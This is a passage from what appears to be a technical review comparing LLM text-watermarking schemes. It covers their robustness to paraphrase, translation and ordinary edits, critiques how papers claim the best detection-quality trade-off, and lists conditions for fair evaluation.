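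How much damage to the text an attacker will tolerate can matter as much as the attack itself. In *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), an automated attack that made repeated edits removed the watermark 26% of the time. The success rate fell to 10% when human reviewers checked the quality of the edited texts. The best automatic quality checkers judged only 77% of the edits correctly, so some apparent successes were texts that a careful user would have rejected.

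By contrast, *Fragile by Design* (2025) proves that under idealised conditions no watermark can be both robust to paraphrasing and imperceptible. The two results are compatible because the theorem allows for a perfect paraphraser, while the experiment used real tools that make mistakes. *Fragile by Design* also argues that robustness remains fragile even against imperfect paraphrasers, and that how fragile it is depends on the attack budget.

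### Which designs resist which attacks

Liang and colleagues built a platform called WaterPark and used it to test ten schemes against twelve kinds of attack, at an FPR of 1%. In one experiment, the ranking of the schemes changed with the strength of the attack. OPT-1.3B continued web texts, and Dipper paraphrased the continuations at settings meant to change 20%, 40% or 60% of the wording. The table gives the TPRs.

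| Scheme | Untouched | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 99.8% | 97.1% | 84.7% | 50.0% |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme | 99.6% | 98.8% | 96.2% | 84.0% |
| Red-green, hashed lists | 99.2% | 95.2% | 85.8% | 55.0% |
| Red-green, fixed list | 96.4% | 94.0% | 91.6% | 84.8% |

As the paraphrasing gets stronger, the fixed list moves from last place to first, though its final lead over Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme is too small to mean much. The exponential watermark moves from first place to last. A benchmark that included only the mildest paraphrase would therefore produce nearly the reverse of the ranking from one that included only the strongest.

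Other attacks favour different designs. For their main comparison, Liang and colleagues had the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct summarise the conclusions of research papers. In the table below, "diluted" means that a single watermarked passage makes up a tenth of an otherwise human-written text, and "translated" means translated into French and back. The third row uses the EWD detector, which gives more weight to high-entropy tokens.

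| Scheme | Untouched | Typing errors | Diluted | Dipper, 40% | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green, fixed list | 99.3% | 93.0% | 85.7% | 87.7% | 92.1% |
| Red-green, hashed lists | 99.3% | 22.2% | 0.0% | 48.5% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EWD | 99.5% | 47.2% | 3.5% | 57.3% | 45.9% |
| Exponential | 99.6% | 95.6% | 86.4% | 56.0% | 66.7% |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme | 99.9% | 97.9% | 87.2% | 73.8% | 97.8% |
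| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 32.1% | 3.9% | 49.8% | 23.2% |

The fixed list resists edits and paraphrases because a token's colour doesn't depend on its neighbours. The exponential watermark hashes its context, but each token provides more evidence, so a short passage is enough for detection even when human text surrounds it. In a separate test on OPT-1.3B, 20 tokens were enough to detect every text with the exponential watermark but only about half of those with the fixed list. The detector for Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme can realign its list of random numbers with the text after insertions and deletions.

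Liang and colleagues used default settings rather than tuning the schemes to equal quality. The green share, γ, was 0.25 for the hashed lists and 0.5 for the fixed list, both with δ = 2. Because γ differs, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hashing, although they present the lists' dependence on context as the only difference. The fixed list's robustness also comes with drawbacks that these tests don't measure. In *WaterBench*, it had the worst overall quality and the most false alarms of the four versions.

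The exponential watermark and the scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues had lower MAUVE scores than most of the others. Liang and colleagues conclude that a provider must give up either robustness or fidelity. However, MAUVE compares whole sets of texts, so a loss of variety under one key could lower the score without making any single text worse.

In the comparison with EWD, only the detector differs, so text quality is the same. The TPR after typing errors still more than doubles, though this gain requires more compute, as with other entropy-based detectors.

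Some of these rankings may not hold for other models or datasets. Liang and colleagues say that the ranking is consistent across both, but their full results include large reversals. After translation, Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme beats the exponential watermark 97.8% to 66.7% on Qwen but loses 15.4% to 92.8% on OPT-1.3B. Several of the Qwen rates equal simple fractions such as 5/6 and 6/7, so they may be based on very few texts.

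A more capable paraphraser narrows the differences between schemes. When ChatGPT rewrote 100 detected texts from each scheme once, the detection rate fell below 30% for every scheme. Liang and colleagues mostly exclude such attackers from the attacks they allow, reasoning that someone with access to a stronger unwatermarked model could use it to write the text directly. They also tested an attacker who trains a substitute detector and uses it to guide the changes. Detection rates then fell below 10% for most schemes, and the fixed list and Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme were again the most resistant.

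### Paraphrase and translation

A watermark that survives paraphrasing in English may not survive translation. Schäfer and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase 200-token texts or translate them into German and French, then ran the detector on the results without translating them back. The table gives TPRs at a nominal FPR of 1% and the net preference score that GPT-4o-mini gave each scheme's text before the attack.

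| Scheme | Net preference before attack | Paraphrased | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | −0.002 | 42.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| DEW, λ = 2.0 | −0.046 | 35.2% | 43.8% | 24.3% |
| DiPmark | −0.047 | 10.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| ATW | −0.048 | 64.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| DEW, λ = 2.5 | −0.108 | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% |
| Red-green, δ = 2 | −0.113 | 19.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| SIR | −0.261 | 63.1% | 21.1% | 18.0% |

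Schäfer and colleagues didn't match the schemes on quality, but DiPmark, ATW and the weaker version of DEW have almost the same net preference score. Of these, ATW is by far the most detectable after paraphrasing, and DEW is by far the most detectable after translation. This is good evidence that the attack can decide the ranking even when quality is equal, though quality is equal here only by net preference score, since ATW's perplexity is well above DEW's.

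The difference comes from how the two schemes use meaning. ATW bases its bias on the meaning of the preceding text, which a paraphrase mostly preserves. But it doesn't give similar scores to candidate words with similar meanings, so a German word may not get the same score as the English word it replaces. DEW gives words with similar meanings similar scores, and its context model covers many languages.

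The two schemes also differ in compute. ATW's detector took 6 seconds per text and DEW's took 0.05, in implementations that nobody had optimised.

The false positive rate may not be 1% after the attack. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge that they set each threshold on unwatermarked English text and changed only the watermarked texts. If ordinary German text scores higher than English under DEW, part of DEW's 43.8% comes from a threshold that is too low for German. Running the detector on unwatermarked German translations would show whether it does.

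The choice of FPR can also change the order. After paraphrasing, SynthID-Text leads the weaker DEW by 42.3% to 35.2% at an FPR of 1%, but DEW leads by 71.1% to 60.7% at 5%. The first gap could be due to chance, since results varied by several points between runs, but the second is larger than that variation.

SynthID-Text also detected about twice as many paraphrases as the red-green watermark here, while Liang and colleagues found the two almost equal after paraphrasing by Dipper. The studies used different paraphrasers, models and settings. Before paraphrasing, one scheme's signal could also have been much further above the detection threshold than the other's in one study but not in the other. The TPR would not show this, because both schemes detected more than 99% of untouched texts in both studies.

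### Ordinary edits

Many people who edit machine-written text aren't trying to hide anything. Qin and colleagues included such users in *EntroBench* and found that common, harmless edits can substantially weaken the watermark signal. They tuned the eight schemes only on the anchor dataset, so on other tasks the schemes' texts may have differed in quality before they were edited.

Results from Liang and colleagues suggest that even a slight edit can make a watermark much harder to detect. Putting Qwen's summaries in lower case reduced the TPR of the hashed red-green watermark from 99.3% to 83.1%, and that of SIR from 97.8% to 42.0%. Lowercasing keeps every word in place, but it can change how the software splits words into tokens and therefore which scores the detector looks up. The effects of small edits can also add up. When Liang and colleagues combined pairs of light edits on another set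 of texts, the exponential watermark's TPR fell by as much as 83 points, while the fixed list's never fell by more than 13.

If the best scheme depends on the edits, a provider could choose its scheme based on the edits it expects. Pratihar and Mukhopadhyay propose a rule for choosing among distortion-free, token-level and meaning-based watermarks. The rule is designed to pick the scheme that is hardest to notice without the key, among those robust enough for the expected edit rate. In their tests on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, it scored highest in a comparison with eight families of watermark. A rule that can switch schemes should at least match the best single one whenever its estimate of the edit rate is right, so this result is less surprising than it sounds. But the provider has to make that estimate before the model writes the text, without knowing whether the user will leave it unchanged,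 correct a few words or translate it.

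## How do papers come to claim the best trade-off?

Anyone who tests a new watermark has to choose the rival schemes, their settings, the texts and the measures. Each choice can favour the new scheme, even when every measurement is accurate. Four papers published between 2024 and 2026 report a better trade-off than earlier schemes, and in each case these choices explain part of the result.

### Four claims

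Giboulot and Furon (2024) describe their scheme, WaterMax, as "breaking" the trade-off between detectability, robustness and quality. WaterMax does not change the model's probabilities. In its main configuration, the model writes ten drafts of the next 16 tokens, and the software scores each draft with the secret key and adds the highest-scoring one to the text. Every draft is close to ordinary model output, so quality should drop very little. Giboulot and Furon acknowledge that this requires extra computation.

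*MorphMark* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) claims a "superior effectiveness-quality trade-off" and reports better detection, robustness and quality than five competing methods. Its red-green watermark varies in strength with how much probability the green tokens already have. Below 15% the watermark does almost nothing, and above that it gets stronger as the probability rises.

*WaterSearch* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports consistent improvements over conventional watermarks, especially in short answers and low-entropy text. The method builds a text in chunks. For each chunk, the model writes one unwatermarked candidate and four with differently seeded watermarks. The software keeps the candidate that best combines similarity to the unwatermarked one with a high share of green tokens.

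Park and colleagues claim that LUNA changes the text less than eight rival watermarks do on all five of the paper's quality measures. LUNA is a tournament watermark that uses 5, 15 or 30 layers, depending on how predictable the next word's part of speech is. After "a quiet", for example, the next word is almost always a noun, so LUNA uses few layers there.

| | WaterMax | MorphMark | WaterSearch | LUNA |
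|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection axis | TPR at an FPR of one in a million | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR, tuned to about 95% | AUROC and TPR at 5% FPR |
| Main quality axis | Perplexity relative to unwatermarked text | Perplexity | Task scores | Absolute change in median perplexity |
| Strengths per rival | Two for red-green; the exponential scheme has none | One, plus a full curve for red-green | One | One |
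| Who set the rivals' strength | WaterMax's designers | MorphMark's designers | WaterSearch's designers, by matching TPR | LUNA's designers |
| Threshold | Formula, checked on Wikipedia texts | Set for 1% FPR on unwatermarked text | Formula, p-value of 0.01 | Set on the same model's unwatermarked text, then on human text |
| Attacks | Word changes, typing errors, translation and back | Word changes, two paraphrasers | Word changes, two paraphrasers | None |
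| Extra compute | Ten drafts per chunk | About 7% more generation time than red-green | Five candidates per chunk | A part-of-speech tagger for generation and detection |

In all four papers, the designers of the new scheme also ran the comparison, and in three they tested most rival schemes at only one watermark strength.

### One point per rival

Park and colleagues compared nine schemes on results averaged over 12 settings (encyclopedia and news texts in each of six languages), and four were Pareto-optimal. The table shows those four, plus the plain red-green watermark and MorphMark.

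| Scheme | AUROC | Absolute change in median perplexity | Pareto-optimal | Detector runs a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWD | 0.9990 | 1.115 | Yes | Yes |
| SWEET | 0.9985 | 0.915 | Yes | Yes |
| Red-green, δ = 2 | 0.9982 | 1.290 | No | No |
| SynthID-Text | 0.9972 | 0.463 | Yes | No |
| LUNA | 0.9959 | 0.045 | Yes | No |
| MorphMark | 0.9902 | 0.425 | No | No |

In Park and colleagues' comparison, the red-green watermark does worse than EWD and than SWEET, a variant that adds the bias only where the model is uncertain. Both need a language model for detection, so neither would dominate the red-green watermark if the comparison included detection compute as a third axis. The result doesn't contradict the red-green watermark's optimality under KL divergence, because Park and colleagues measure text quality by perplexity.

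LUNA is the only scheme that dominates MorphMark. Without LUNA in the comparison, MorphMark would be on the frontier, with the smallest change in perplexity. A paper's claim that its scheme is on the frontier can therefore be true at publication but stop being true once a later scheme dominates it.

Wang and colleagues found that MorphMark beats the red-green watermark on both detection and quality. In Park and colleagues' results, neither method is better on both, since the red-green watermark is more detectable and MorphMark stays closer to the original text. Both results can be correct because Wang and colleagues set δ to 1.25, while Park and colleagues set it to 2, and the weaker bias makes the red-green watermark harder to detect.

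Wang and colleagues' best evidence is a plot of perplexity against TPR after an attack that replaces 30% of the words with synonyms. It compares both schemes at a range of strengths, and MorphMark does better throughout. In their main test on OPT-1.3B, the five rivals had nearly equal perplexities, between 11.48 and 11.59. After the synonym attack, the best of them kept a TPR of 84.5%, while the strongest version of MorphMark kept 96.0% at a perplexity of 11.36. With 400 texts, sampling error can't explain a gap that large. Without an attack, nearly every scheme detected at least 99% of texts, so the claim depends on robustness.

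MorphMark's gain comes from adding its signal where green tokens are already likely, much as Wouters's rule does. If green tokens have half the probability, this version of MorphMark raises their share to 96%, and the red-green rule with δ = 1.25 raises it to 78%. If they have only 2%, MorphMark doesn't change their share, while the red-green rule raises it to 7%. When a green token has nearly all the probability, MorphMark always picks it, so part of its advantage in perplexity comes from greedier sampling.

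The theory behind MorphMark supports it less than the plot does. Wang and colleagues prove that a watermark should move a larger share of the red tokens' probability to green tokens when green tokens are more likely. An ordinary red-green watermark already does this. With δ = 1.25, it moves 5% of the red tokens' probability when green tokens have 2% of the total probability, 55% when they have 50%, and 71% when they have 98%. So the theorem doesn't explain why MorphMark's steeper rule should be better.

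The test of MorphMark on code is too small to establish that it has the best trade-off. StarCoder2-3B solved 41 of 164 programming problems without a watermark, 39 with MorphMark and 34 with EWD. MorphMark's five-problem lead over EWD could easily be chance, and the test did not include the plain red-green watermark.

### How LUNA's lead depends on the comparison

SynthID-Text changed median perplexity 10.4 times as much as LUNA did, and its AUROC was 0.0013 higher. At a false positive rate of 5%, LUNA missed 1.3% of watermarked texts and SynthID-Text missed 0.7%. Part of LUNA's apparent advantage comes from how Park and colleagues configured the two schemes.

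LUNA uses 5 tournament layers at about a quarter of positions, 15 at half and 30 at the remaining quarter. Park and colleagues matched SynthID-Text to LUNA by the expected number of tournament candidates. That number doubles with each layer, so the positions with 30 layers account for almost the whole total. As a result, SynthID-Text used 28 layers at nearly every position, while LUNA averaged about 16.

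But the software never draws those candidates. Matching by layers would reflect the work it actually does, and would have given SynthID-Text about 16 layers. Fewer layers would probably have reduced both its effect on the text and its detectability. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the factor of 10.4 is specific to their way of matching.

They also built a version of SynthID-Text that varies its depth with the model's entropy. It changed perplexity by 0.079 and had an AUROC of 0.9960, so LUNA's advantage over SynthID-Text shrinks from a factor of 10.4 to 1.8. This version's detector has to run the model, but LUNA's doesn't.

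LUNA's headline figure of 0.045 also benefits from tuning on the test results. The scheme can predict the next part of speech from the previous one, two or three. For each of the 12 settings, Park and colleagues chose the number that gave the smallest change in perplexity on the evaluation texts and reported that change. They disclose this and also give the results with the number held fixed across settings, which are 0.123, 0.100 and 0.138.

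Chance alone could produce much of the drop to 0.045. Suppose the three versions differ only by random noise and each has a true change of zero. Keeping the smallest of three independent absolute changes would then cut the average by about 58%. The actual cut, from an average of 0.120 to 0.045, was 63%. (The three versions share the same unwatermarked texts, so they aren't fully independent.)

With a fixed number, LUNA still changed perplexity less than any of the eight other published schemes. Its advantage over SynthID-Text fell to between 3.4 and 4.6 times, and the version guided by model entropy beat it on both AUROC and perplexity. LUNA's lead over the published schemes therefore seems real but much smaller than the headline figure.

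Park and colleagues also mark a "sweet spot" on their plot, where the AUROC is above 0.99 and the perplexity change is below 0.1. LUNA reaches it in 9 of the 12 settings, and no published rival reaches it in more than 2. But nothing about detection or reading makes 0.1 a natural limit. With a limit of 0.5, the averages for SynthID-Text and MorphMark would also qualify. Requiring an AUROC of 0.996 would exclude LUNA. Two of the three versions with a fixed number also miss the region on average, and the third barely enters it, with a perplexity change of 0.0999.

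### Buying a better curve

WaterMax shows most clearly what computation can buy. In its simplest form, the model writes n complete texts and the provider keeps the one with the lowest p-value. Since each text is an independent try, the detection rate is

TPR = 1 − (1 − FPR)^n.

At an FPR of one in a million, reaching a TPR of 96% by choosing among whole texts would require generating more than three million of them. Choosing among drafts of short chunks requires far less generation, because every chunk adds evidence. With nine chunks and 15 drafts of each, the TPR is also 96%, but the model writes only 15 times as many tokens as the final text contains.

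In their main tests, Giboulot and Furon used 16 chunks and ten drafts. The best of ten random scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which over 16 chunks gives a z-score of 1.54 × √16, or 6.2. Their formula then predicts a TPR of about 99%. If the drafts differ enough, this prediction depends on the number of chunks and drafts, not on the length of the text or the entropy of each token.

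On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WaterMax came close to this prediction at every temperature, in texts of at most 256 tokens. The exponential watermark was highly detectable only at high temperatures. The red-green watermark with δ = 3 was less detectable than WaterMax and raised perplexity more. On Phi-3-mini, which has more entropy, all three schemes were easy to detect, and the exponential watermark had almost no effect on perplexity. On Llama-2-7B-chat, which has less entropy, the exponential and red-green watermarks did very badly. WaterMax therefore has a large lead or almost none, depending on the model tested.

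Text length matters in the same way. When Giboulot and Furon allowed up to 1,024 tokens, the detection rate approached 100% at the same FPR, so they had to compare p-values instead. A provider that marks only long texts would gain little from the extra drafts.

The extra drafts made generation about five times slower. On one processor, generating the benchmark's 296 texts took roughly 30 minutes with WaterMax and 6 minutes with either competing watermark. The slowdown is smaller than the tenfold increase in tokens because the processor can generate the drafts of a chunk in parallel.

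WaterMax also needs a long hash window. Its drafts often share words, and with a short window those words would get the same scores in every draft. Giboulot and Furon therefore base each score on the current token and the five before it. They used the same six-token window for the other watermarks, which don't need it and are more fragile with it. If an attacker replaces 5% of the tokens, only 0.95^6, or 74%, of WaterMax's scores survive. By Giboulot and Furon's formula, its TPR then falls from 99% to about 39%. A red-green watermark that hashes one preceding token would keep 90% of its scores. Giboulot and Furon found that WaterMax was the most robust scheme at low temperatures, but they compared it with unusually fragile versions of the others. Even with the long window, the exponential watermark resisted some attacks better than WaterMax at temperatures of 1 and above.

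The choice of window can also put WaterMax at a disadvantage. In their 2025 study of watermarking by paraphrase, Fernandez and colleagues found WaterMax only weakly detectable in every configuration they tried. They hashed two preceding tokens for the schemes they compared. If they did the same for WaterMax, their window was shorter than its designers recommend, which may partly explain the poor result.

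The same study shows how extra computation can change a ranking. With ordinary sampling, the exponential watermark had the best trade-off, followed by MorphMark and SynthID-Text. Fernandez and colleagues then tried beam search, which improved the curves of all four schemes that could use it. The exponential watermark could not use it because it is deterministic. Providers with enough compute for beam search might therefore prefer a different scheme from providers without it.

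But their quality measure favours beam search, because they used cross entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) and beam search is designed to find probable text. Lin and colleagues tried a search with five beams on the tasks of *WaterBench*, where the score is mostly overlap with a reference answer. Beam search scored 7.9, while the ordinary red-green watermark with a single text scored 11.8. The models, tasks and watermark strengths differ between the two studies, but the contrast shows why one kind of quality measure isn't enough.

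### Giving a rival the same budget

WaterSearch's main comparison is between choosing from five candidates for each chunk and a method that generates only one text. With the red-green watermark on Llama-2-7B-chat, WaterSearch raised the average task score from 11.8 to 16.1 at a similar true positive rate. In a further test, Lin and colleagues let an ordinary red-green watermark choose among five candidates as well. It averaged 15.7, compared with 16.4 for WaterSearch, and did better on three of the ten tasks. If detection was equal in this test, about 85% of the gain over a single text comes from having five candidates to choose from, and the rest comes from the different seeds.

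The competing schemes also had low scores. Like Tu and colleagues, Lin and colleagues compared the schemes at a true positive rate of about 95%, which requires very strong watermarks on short answers. On the nine original tasks, WaterSearch raised the red-green watermark's score from 10.7 to 14.8. Tu and colleagues measured 28.3 without a watermark, so WaterSearch recovered less than a quarter of the points lost to watermarking.

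Detection did not improve on every task. When Lin and colleagues applied WaterSearch to the version that bans red tokens, the TPR on one code-completion task fell from 97.5% to 92.0% and the FPR rose from 0% to 2%, while the task score rose by only 1.3 points. Neither operating point dominates the other, since detection is better without WaterSearch and the task score is better with it.

Other watermarks could also use extra drafts, as WaterMax does. Giboulot and Furon note that their method can use other watermarks' scores and sampling rules, as long as the same prompt can produce different texts. For example, a weak red-green watermark might have an average z-score of only 3 over 256 tokens. This takes a δ of about 0.4 if green tokens have half the probability at every position. The detection rates below come from Giboulot and Furon's formula, extended to include the bias and assuming independent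 drafts.

| Method | Drafts per chunk | TPR at an FPR of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Weak bias alone | 1 | 4% |
| Selection alone | 3 | 3% |
| Weak bias and selection | 3 | 98% |
| Selection alone (WaterMax) | 10 | 99% |

A slight bias could replace seven of the ten drafts. WaterMax is at one end of a range of schemes, with no bias and the most computation. Whether it is the best choice for a given amount of computation depends on how much a slight bias harms the text when combined with fewer drafts, which Giboulot and Furon did not test.

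A fair comparison should give the unwatermarked model the same compute budget too. A provider willing to generate ten drafts could leave out the watermark and keep the draft that reads best. The quality lost to the watermark should be measured against that draft rather than a single ordinary one.

### What a fair comparison has to fix

Each condition below rules out a way to score well without a better watermark. These loopholes matter most when an automated search designs the schemes, as in *AutoMark*, because a search that maximises a score will use any shortcut that raises it.

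| What to fix or report | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Full curves for every scheme | A designer compares the new scheme's best setting with a rival's worst |
| Equal tuning effort, on separate texts | Rivals keep their default settings while the new scheme fits the test |
| FPR, measured on many unwatermarked texts | The detector flags almost everything |
| Text length | The watermark suppresses the end token, and long texts supply the evidence |
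| Temperature | A higher one creates entropy for the watermark, or a lower one makes the text more predictable |
| Compute and memory, for generation and detection | The provider writes a million drafts to keep one, or stores every text it has written |
| Attack and attack budget | The signal sits in a feature that the test attack never changes, such as line breaks |
| Fresh keys after tuning | The chosen key happens to suit the test texts |
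| Error bars over prompts, keys and runs | The designer reports the luckiest of many runs |
| At least two unlike quality measures | Loops lower the perplexity, or padding impresses an LLM judge |

The simplest shortcut is to store every text the model generates and look it up later. An automated search that doesn't limit memory could find this solution, but it isn't a watermark. Limits on compute therefore have to cover the detector's memory and its access to the model as well as its running time.

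Fresh keys matter because trying many keys is another way of choosing among drafts. If someone scores a single unwatermarked text with 50 different keys, the highest z-score will average about 2.2, which is enough to pass a test with an FPR of 2%. A search that can adjust the key could raise its score this way without improving the method. The final test should use keys drawn after all tuning has ended, with the FPR reported for each key.

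Using two quality measures helps only if they miss different problems. Perplexity and surprisal, two of Park and colleagues' five measures, both depend on the same scoring model's probabilities, so one adds little to the other. A task score would complement perplexity better because it would expose a model that answers every prompt with the same fluent paragraph, which could have low perplexity and be easy to detect. Researchers also have to compare several answers to the same prompt to catch a model that gives the same good answer each time.

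Error bars matter more as a search tries more designs. Suppose a search tests 1,000 designs, all with a true TPR of 90%, on 500 watermarked texts each. The measured rates have a standard error of 1.3 points, so the luckiest design will appear to catch about 94%. An ordinary error bar around that figure would be misleading because it doesn't account for picking the best of 1,000 results. Retesting the winner with new prompts and keys would give a measured rate of about 90%.
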